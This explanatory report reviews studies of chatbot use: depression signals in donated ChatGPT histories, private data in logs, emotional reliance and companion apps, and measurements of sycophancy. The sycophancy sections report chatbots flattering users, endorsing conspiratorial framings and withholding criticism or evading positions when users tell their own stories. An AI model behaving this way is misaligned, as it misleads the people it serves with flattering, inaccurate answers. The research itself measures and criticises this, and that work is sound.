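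Some users told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic doesn't say how many. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor or a lawyer is of little use to these people, so the quality of the chatbot's own answer matters much more. Anthropic plans to write tests for high-stakes subjects with such users in mind. It also acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would have asked otherwise. In the same study, Claude's replies to requests for guidance were flattering most often on spirituality and relationships.

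### How people with symptoms of depression use ChatGPT

Most transcript studies include almost no information about the people who wrote the messages. For a paper published in July 2026, 766 people donated their ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues and filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms, though it isn't a diagnosis. The 195 people who scored 10 or more donated 46,490 conversations, and the 571 who scored lower donated 140,603.

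The table gives the average for each group, with every person counting equally however much they used ChatGPT.

| Measure | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations involving an interpersonal problem | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
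| Use between 23:00 and 04:59 | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations seeking emotional support (health-heavy subset) | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Level of disclosure, from 1 to 5 (same subset) | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| ChatGPT recommended a professional (health exchanges only) | 16.0% | 16.9% |

The differences are clear but modest. Even in the group with more symptoms, about 94% of conversations were not about mental health. People in that group used "I", "me" and "my" more often than the other group (30.8 times per 1,000 words, against 25.3), and they used more absolute words such as "always" and "never". Earlier research had linked both habits to depression.

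The 11.3% figure is far too high as an estimate of how often people with more symptoms seek support from ChatGPT, because it comes from a subset in which health conversations are overrepresented. The researchers labelled support-seeking only in the 23,257 conversations about health or mental health and an equal number of others chosen at random. Health conversations make up half of that subset but only 12.4% of all conversations. People with more symptoms sought support in 19.8% of the health conversations and 1.6% of the random ones, compared with 12.5% and 0.6% for other users. If both groups discuss health equally often, people with more symptoms sought support in roughly 4% of all their conversations and other users in roughly 2%, which is still a ratio of about two to one.

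Neither group was especially nocturnal, since six hours is a quarter of the day, but the people with more symptoms were more likely to be typing at an hour when friends are asleep and most clinics are closed. Sehgal and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including insomnia, rumination, shift work and caring for someone, but the logs don't show which it was.

The survey also covers only two weeks, while the median donor's history had 13 active months, so someone who was depressed in the spring of 2026 may have been fine for most of that time. To check this, the researchers looked at only the 90 days before the survey. The gap in mental-health conversations widened slightly, to 6.5% against 3.2%, which makes it more likely that the difference is connected to how people were feeling at the time.

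The near-equal rates of professional referral are probably the most worrying result, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the others. ChatGPT didn't know anyone's score, so it could respond only to what people wrote. People with more symptoms disclosed more and asked for support more often, so one might expect ChatGPT to refer them more often. After adjusting for topic, model and other factors, the researchers estimated that their referral rate was 2.6 points higher, with a 95% range from about zero to 5 points. A modest increase is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. The right rate is also unclear. Some questions, such as those about hay fever, don't need a referral every time, and Sehgal and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a prompt that appears too often.

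The labels came from gpt-4o-mini, and the researchers describe them as exploratory and unvalidated. Labeling errors would mostly make the differences between the groups look smaller, unless the model mislabels one group's writing more than the other's. The study can't show whether using ChatGPT made anyone's symptoms better or worse, which is a separate question from how much people come to depend on it.

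### Could the logs be used to screen for depression?

A company that can read its users' chats might want to use them to find people who need help. Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the language in a person's chat history could predict a symptom score of 10 or more. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.591, which is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random person who scored 10 or more than to a random person who scored below 10. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

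At its default setting, the model flagged about 279 people, of whom 95 (34.1%) had a score of 10 or more and 184 did not. Those 95 were 48.7% of all the people with such a score, and the model missed the other 100. Choosing 279 people at random would have found about 71, so reading a person's entire chat history was only a little better than guessing.

The researchers conclude that this is much too weak to justify screening private histories without telling users, which seems right. Their model relied on counting types of words, so a more sophisticated one might do better. But a false alarm would still be serious, because it would mean telling someone that a company has read their messages and thinks they are depressed.

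### What private details the logs contain

People rarely use ChatGPT only to express emotion. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, one author read 400 conversations that a classifier had labelled as mainly expressive, 100 from each of four countries. Nearly all of them also asked for information, advice or help with a task. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. Someone in India described a long-distance relationship at length before asking whether the age gap would be acceptable there. No second coder checked this reading, so it doesn't give reliable percentages.

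The usual advice never to tell a chatbot anything personal is hard to follow because a useful answer in these conversations depends on private details. Someone who asks about a medicine without mentioning their symptoms will get a generic reply.

Some of the details identify people directly. The Post found more than 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers in its 47,000 shared chats, according to an extract in DrWeb's Domain's *How People Really Use ChatGPT, According to 47,000 Conversations Shared Online* (2025). Some were public, but others appeared to be private, including those of administrators at a religious school in Minnesota. One man asked for a letter to persuade his ex-wife to let him see their children again, and included names and locations.

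Identifying details also turn up in requests that don't look personal. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in WildChat. Someone who pastes in a letter from the immigration office for translation, for example, shares their name, address and case number without meaning to confide in anyone. WildChat's publishers remove the identifying details their software detects, but software that looks for names and numbers can't recognise everything sensitive. Mireshghallah and colleagues point to users who described their sexual preferences or drug use in detail.

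A message can be intimate without identifying anyone. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides disclosure into four levels of depth, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. Its sample message for the deepest level, from a simulated user, describes someone whose chest tightens before they press send and who feels like a fraud. A privacy filter would find nothing to remove from it. A phone number is easy to remove but may reveal very little about how someone feels.

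Much of the private information in chat logs is also about people other than the user. Faisal describes a New York hedge-fund worker who uploads transcripts of his dates for Claude to analyze, and a psychotherapist in Portugal who uploads transcripts of client sessions to ChatGPT to review her own work. Faisal doesn't say whether the dates or the clients had agreed to this. What clients tell a therapist can end up in a chatbot's logs even if they would never have typed it into one themselves.

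### What can happen to stored chats

OpenAI's own staff may read users' conversations with ChatGPT. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has millions of messages to go through and can't keep up with the disturbing content. One former reader said the work felt like reading people's diaries.

Courts can also demand chats. In a lawsuit, each side normally has to hand over relevant documents, including saved chats, in a process called discovery. A columnist at Above the Law was alarmed by the Post's findings because people were saying too much and getting wrong advice, all of it "memorialized for future use and discovery". An employee who asks ChatGPT to help draft a complaint against her manager may mention that she had been looking for another job anyway. If she told her lawyer the same thing, that conversation would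 usually be confidential, but she can't count on the same protection for a chat.

Users can lose control of their chats through a lawsuit they are not part of. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names makes users harder to identify, but someone who knows a family might still recognise a detailed account of its custody dispute.

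A company can also go bankrupt and may then have to sell its users' chats. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported the following month that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale of users' chats. Their concern is understandable, because many people used Character.AI for company and some told its characters things they had told nobody else.

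The auction went ahead anyway, and in early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company says the service will keep running and that user data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

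## Emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance on ChatGPT seems to be rare, and a small group of users accounts for most of the emotional conversation. But ChatGPT has so many users that even a rate well under 1% could mean more than a million people a week. Much less is known about how reliance affects people. The heaviest users of chatbots tend to be lonelier and socialize less. Heavy use may contribute to this, but lonely people also have more reason to talk to a chatbot, and no study has fully separated the two explanations.

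### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues made the first large measurement of emotional use, which OpenAI published in March 2025. They searched more than 3 million Advanced Voice Mode conversations for emotional cues. In this mode, people talk aloud with ChatGPT and one model (then GPT-4o) processes the sound directly. The researchers chose voice because they expected live speech to encourage emotional use.

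The study compared heavy voice users with a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were those who, on at least one day of the study, were among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages. The researchers repeated this selection on a rolling basis and kept everyone they had picked, so the group grew to several thousand. The random sample doesn't represent people who only type.

Heavy users triggered the classifiers more often than the comparison group, and more than twice as often for some cues, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The two groups differed less in their answers to a short survey in November 2024, which 4,076 people answered, 1,743 of them heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group felt this way. The survey probably missed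 many people who mainly use ChatGPT by voice, because it appeared only on the website and the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

The most important result is that the cues are spread very unevenly among users. For three months, the team followed about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. For most cues, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. So even most heavy users use ChatGPT for something other than comfort or company.

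The team fitted a straight line to the daily rate of cues for each person with at least 14 days of activity, to see whether people became more emotional over time. Most people's lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's sloped upwards. The logs can't show why. The cause could be the way ChatGPT talks, or an event in the person's life, such as a divorce.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, MIT Media Lab's joint summary of the research, concludes that emotional engagement is rare in real-world use. Its figure of nearly 40 million interactions seems to count classifications rather than conversations, but the conclusion seems sound. If anything, the research's focus on voice should have made emotional use look more common than it is across ChatGPT, because voice conversations contain more of it.

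In a separate set of 398,707 voice and text conversations from October and November 2024, most classifiers for affective cues fired between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text in a trial, they found no clear sign that voice led to more emotional conversations, and on several measures the typed ones contained more affective cues. They think that people who want an emotional conversation choose the voice mode, which would explain both results.

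### How many people rely on ChatGPT

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) contains OpenAI's first estimate of how many of its users show signs of emotional reliance. GPT-5 was the default model at the time. OpenAI looked for people who seemed exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It also published estimates for two kinds of mental health crisis.

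| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users | People, at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

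The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* bases its conversion on 800 million users. The last column uses the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI claimed in autumn 2026, according to the Polish media site Press.pl. It assumes the rates haven't changed, though they may well have, since OpenAI has replaced its models and added safeguards. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but the company doesn't appear to have published new estimates of how many users are affected. The user count may also be too high because of duplicate accounts and devices, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes.

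The percentages could be too high or too low. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, which could inflate figures this small, but it will also miss people who never mention the friends or duties they neglect.

A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure for heightened attachment would still be 0.15% if the same people showed it every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if different people did each week. Because attachment tends to last and suicidal crises often pass, the yearly rate is presumably much closer to the weekly rate for attachment than for suicidal crises.

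Flagged users don't seem to talk about their attachment constantly. At the July 2025 volumes of 700 million users and 18 billion messages a week, 0.15% of users would be 1.05 million and 0.03% of messages would be 5.4 million. That is about five flagged messages per flagged user per week, compared with about 26 messages of any kind from the average user. The estimate of five is rough because OpenAI doesn't say whether its share of messages includes ChatGPT's replies.

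Using a chatbot for comfort is far more common than relying on it in OpenAI's sense. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite recent American surveys in which 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Even the 4% figure is more than 25 times OpenAI's estimate, though the surveys cover all chatbots and aren't limited to a single week.

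OpenAI published the estimates with an update meant to make ChatGPT encourage ties with other people. In one sample reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to AI that it is there to add to what people give them. In 507 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. However, across the three subjects in the table, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgments. The test also measured only what ChatGPT wrote, and it remains unknown whether users who received the new replies later saw more of their friends.

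### Affective conversations with Claude

Claude's users also rarely seek companionship. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic classified conversations as affective if they were personal exchanges driven by an emotional or psychological need, including coaching, counselling, relationship advice, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. Anthropic excluded requests for stories and other content, and found that 131,484 of 4,459,238 conversations from April 2025 (2.9%) were affective.

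Most of these conversations were about advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it. But in longer conversations, people who had come for counselling or coaching sometimes began treating Claude as a companion, and a count based on why people start a conversation would miss these cases.

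Anthropic also measured whether people's mood changed during a conversation. Claude rated users' messages on a five-step scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1), and Anthropic compared the first three messages with the last three in conversations with at least six. On average, people ended coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations slightly more positively than they began.

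This is weak evidence that Claude made anyone feel better because, as Anthropic acknowledges, people normally state a problem first and say thanks last. Someone who opens with "I've ruined everything with my brother" and closes with "OK, thanks, I'll call him" moves up the scale whether or not they feel better. People who felt worse may also have closed the window without writing a message that showed it. The result does make it less likely that conversations with Claude typically become more negative, which was one of the company's worries.

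Anthropic's data don't show whether people rely on Claude, because Anthropic didn't track individual users and so couldn't distinguish many people who each vent once from one person who vents every night. A conversation that reliably cheers someone up might also be why they come back. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, and Anthropic raised the possibility that people could get used to unconditional support that they rarely get from one another.

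### What the month-long trial randomised

Alongside the study of voice users, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a randomised trial of how chatbots affect people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished and received $100.

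The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT:

- text only
- a neutral voice with a professional manner
- an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive

They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

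Questionnaires measured the four outcomes. Loneliness is how isolated people feel, and socialising is how much contact they have with family and friends. Emotional dependence covers feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. Problematic use is compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life.

The table shows the effects in the March 2025 version of the paper, adjusted for people's starting scores and daily time using ChatGPT. A minus sign means a lower score.

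| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | none reported | +0.03 (not significant) | none reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

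The effects of the assigned conditions are small. Participants' initial loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of the usual spread between people. The largest effect, 0.11 points of dependence, is about a seventh.

These effects may not be real, because the analysis adjusted for time spent and the assigned condition itself changed how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for that long was average. Comparing them at equal times loses the main benefit of randomisation, which is that the groups are alike at the start. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a reworded version of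 the paper, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse whichever condition they were in.

That last result has received a lot of attention, but the researchers didn't assign how much people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use could have made people more dependent and less sociable, or people who became more dependent and less sociable could have started using it more. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week will see fewer people and may well talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for scores at the start of the month doesn't account for changes like this later in the month.

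For some people, loneliness may have come before heavier chatbot use. Phang and colleagues report that participants who socialised less before the trial went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising was stronger, at −0.217, but time spent still accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

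The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The participants were also not very dependent to begin with. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day when the rules required five, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. Because the trial paid people to complete a daily task, it is weak evidence about people who choose to talk to ChatGPT late into the night. A trial that randomly limited how long existing heavy users could chat would be a much better test.

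### Loneliness in later studies

There is good evidence that a chatbot can ease loneliness for a short time. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites research by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The benefit seemed to come largely from feeling heard. People with depression or anxiety may also value a companion that is available at any hour.

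The benefit is harder to find over longer periods. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, some texted with another first-year student they had never met, some chatted daily with a very supportive chatbot, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted with another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

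This experiment had a group without a chatbot, which makes it more informative than the ChatGPT trial in that respect. There was no sign that two weeks with a supportive chatbot made students lonelier. At most, they missed out on the benefit of texting a stranger. First-year students are surrounded by people who want to make friends, so the result may not apply to housebound older people.

Loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, summarises a study that surveyed more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, and lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions.

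*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) investigated how chatbots might lower well-being. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were still heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being. Time spent with others in person accounted for much of this link, because heavier users spent less time with others and people who did so had lower well-being.

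The effect is very small, though. People whose intensity of chatbot use was one standard deviation higher at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less of that time went with about 0.15 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of less than 0.03 standard deviations. The team also measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Depression, for example, may lead someone to withdraw from friends, feel worse and turn to Character.AI.

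The 439 participants who returned may be unrepresentative too, since nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't. Among those 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, which at least shows that many people can give it up.

### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Some of the strongest evidence that people become attached to chatbots comes from how they react when a company changes or withdraws one. In February 2023, the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Users called their companions "cold" and "lobotomized", according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026). When the companion app Soulmate closed later that year, users held digital funerals. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to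 their best human friend.

ChatGPT's users had a similar shock in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many people found colder. Some had used GPT-4o for more than a year by then. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) dates the rise in posts about emotional engagement on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum to GPT-4o's release. After users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then retired it for good on 13 February 2026.

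*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues that compared the two episodes by classifying 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

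People who post on these forums are probably more devoted than most users, so these percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT's users in general. Attachment also wasn't the only cause of the protest over GPT-4o, according to a Syracuse University researcher who analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, such as giving the model a name or calling it a friend. The researcher concluded that being forced to switch mattered more than attachment.

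Still, 27% of those posts is about 400, and some people were almost certainly grieving. De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is bad in itself, since it can give people a sense of security, but he sees a risk that it leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. Even a change that protects people can hurt them. *“Death” of a Chatbot* calls Character.AI's ban on minors much needed, but some users described it as "absolute hell".

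### Attachment, addiction or something else

Psychologists disagree about whether any of this is attachment in the technical sense. Attachment theory began as an explanation of the bond between infants and their carers. An article from Harvard lists its four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close to someone, being distressed at separation, turning to them for comfort, and feeling secure enough because of them to explore the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four.

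However, a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that people can form personally meaningful connections with them, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The review instead describes a wide spectrum of involvement.

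The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The review shows only that the existing evidence for attachment falls short, not that attachment is impossible. Some of that evidence is thin, and one study that De Freitas relies on had 14 participants. Reddit posts are good evidence of distress at separation, but people also mourn a pub that closes, so distress alone doesn't show attachment. It is much harder to show that a chatbot makes people secure enough to take more risks in the rest of their lives, because researchers would have to follow them outside the chat.

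The case for calling heavy use an addiction is weaker. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* warns that at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction" already exist, all modelled on criteria for substance use, and calls for convincing evidence of harm and loss of control before anyone uses the label. Under such criteria, a translator who feels uneasy when ChatGPT is down could score points for withdrawal, even if the unease is only about a deadline. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* similarly warns that such scales may confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a useful tool.

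Some people describe their own use as an addiction. Researchers at Drexel University studied 318 Reddit posts by teenagers about companion chatbots and found all six standard components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse after trying to quit. The posts show that such cases exist, but they came from people who were already worried, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

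An experiment cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, then followed up with them four weeks later. The word games were more habit-forming. This makes it unlikely that most people who try companions get hooked on them, though a group of 183 would probably contain very few of the people most at risk.

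Looking directly for harm is more practical than relying on the label. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, uses Anthropic classifiers that count calling the AI a friend as attachment, separately from dependency. They also don't count long conversations alone as dependency if the person is coping and has other support.

Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. The sample excluded pure role-play. Five annotators looked for signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive or that reduces independence, and separately for harm, such as withdrawal from other people. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Harm was visible in 10.5% of the conversations.

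Signs of overreliance appeared in 72 conversations and harm in 12, so at least 60 of the 72 showed no harm. Some of those users may have been harmed without mentioning it. But a chatbot that warned users at every sign of overreliance would mostly warn people who seem fine. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies step in gradually, when several signs keep recurring together.

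## How often chatbots agree with and flatter users

In the 47,000 shared conversations that The Washington Post analysed, ChatGPT opened about 17,500 replies with a word like "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as it opened with "no" or "wrong". This count is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, although Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* took it as a sign of a major problem.

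At least 59% of replies opened with neither kind of word. The two kinds together opened about 19,250 replies, and the 47,000 conversations must contain at least one reply each. The real share is probably much higher, because many conversations have several replies.

A "yes" can also be the right answer, as when someone asks whether Lyon is in France, or simple compliance, as when someone asks for a shorter letter and gets "Yes, here it is". If users were right ten times as often as they were wrong, a perfectly honest chatbot would produce the Post's ratio. A "no" can be flattering too, as in "No, you're not overreacting". The ratio therefore measures agreement without showing how much of it was warranted.

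The Post's examples are more worrying than its count. One user asked about Ford Motor Company's role in "the breakdown of America", and ChatGPT called the company's support for the North American Free Trade Agreement "a calculated betrayal disguised as progress". Another typed a few words linking Google's parent company, the film *Monsters, Inc.* and a "global domination plan". ChatGPT replied, "Let's line up the pieces", and described the film as an allegory that disclosed a corporate New World Order. Both users' wording showed which answer they wanted. The *Monsters, Inc.* reply, as Gizmodo quotes it, doesn't begin with "yes", so a count based on opening words would leave it out.

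Even these examples don't show what ChatGPT would have told someone who asked about Ford in neutral terms. Finding that out takes an experiment.

### Tests with a verdict or a second side

Researchers need one of two things to separate sycophancy from deserved agreement: an independent standard of what is right, or answers to the same question from people who want opposite replies. For example, a chatbot that tells both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong is probably telling at least one of them what they want to hear.

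*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for personal advice that uses both methods. The tests measure how far a model goes to protect a user's "face", the self-image that people try to keep up in front of others. A model can protect it by approving of a bad decision or by avoiding a correction that the user needs.

The independent standard comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. One poster found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The forum's top answer blamed the poster, because visitors should take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the eight models in the 2025 paper cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum blamed them, with individual models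 ranging from 18% to 65%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with people who had answered the same 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Part of that gap is probably manners, since strangers on the internet can be brusque, and a kind word often does no harm. The models also accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people, which is harder to excuse. For example, someone who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. The model offered strategies, while a human replied that the fear was a good ally.

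The newest ELEPHANT results are from November 2026. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots both in the ordinary web app and through the API, which programmers use to send text to a model directly. The table shows how often the replies were sycophantic, averaged over four behaviours.

| Model | Web app | API |
|---|---|---|
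| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The researchers measured three of the behaviours (validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing) on 1,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster. For the fourth, they gave each model both sides of 1,000 conflicts and counted how often it cleared both parties.

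The difference between app and API matters because 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy used the API, according to a review that Klem and Peters cite. If the app usually flatters more, those studies understate how much chatbots flatter ordinary users. Companies add their own instructions to the app, often to make it warmer, but the experiment can't show whether these caused the gap. The gap was reversed for DeepSeek, which cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% in the app.

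The 81.6% comes from a test made up of conflicts in which readers blamed somebody, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's ordinary replies are sycophantic. Some of the softened criticism may also be tact. Telling both sides they are in the right can be consistent too. In one conflict, told from both sides, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out to a sports bar without making dinner, and the mother asks about a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A sensible person might think that the teenager can be annoyed and the mother can go out, but the models had to give a one-word verdict. Still, the forum had blamed one side in each of these conflicts, so it seems unlikely that nobody was at fault in 43% of them, let alone 82%.

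### The same story told about someone else

A model could also fail these tests because it judges everyone more leniently than Reddit's users do. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by comparing each model with itself. They first asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator" in 200 posts from the same forum, as if the narrator were someone other than the user. Then they sent each post again as a message from the user.

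GPT-5 judged that the narrator had acted wrongly in 143 of the 200 posts. When the user presented those 143 stories as their own, its replies to 58 of them (40.6%) no longer implied any wrongdoing. It criticised the user in only 2 of the 57 cases where it had cleared the narrator. Random variation between replies can't account for such a lopsided result. Across the seven models, the share of criticism dropped when the story came from the user ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3.

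These figures are somewhat too high because the two conditions had different instructions. In one condition, the models were told to comment on the narrator's actions, but the user's version came without any instruction, so a model might have left out criticism because nobody had asked for it. Posts on this forum normally ask for a verdict anyway, so this difference probably explains only part of the gap.

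Li and colleagues then added a note telling the model how the user had been feeling lately and kept everything else the same, which makes this comparison cleaner. On average, loneliness raised the share of criticism withheld by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Since even joy had a sizeable effect, the users' vulnerability can't be the only explanation. Any mention of the user's feelings seems to have made the models less critical, and the effect of loneliness was about five points larger than that of joy.

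In the researchers' example, a man serving on a jury recognises the defendant as someone he disliked at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when the man was presented as a third party. When he was presented as the user, it said that it might have been better to disclose the connection. When the model was also told that the user was feeling sad, it called his sense of satisfaction understandable.

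With a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, the models almost never switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Instead, they stopped taking a position, which the researchers call evasive sycophancy. When GPT-4o read that the user was angry, the share of its earlier disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63 percentage points. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 of the 400 posts, so this rise amounts to about 24 replies.

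Evasion is hard to spot because the reply can look balanced. A tactful friend might also hold back criticism from someone who is distressed, but the friend can raise it a week later, while a chatbot usually waits for the user to bring it up. It is unclear how common such evasion is in ordinary use. In donated ChatGPT histories, Sehgal and colleagues found no robust difference in how sycophantic the chatbot was toward people with more and fewer symptoms of depression.

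### Real requests for guidance

Anthropic's study of 37,657 requests for personal guidance shows how often Claude was sycophantic in real conversations, in March and April 2026. To judge each conversation, a classifier considered whether Claude:

- was willing to push back
- kept its position when the user challenged it
- gave praise in proportion to the merit of the user's ideas
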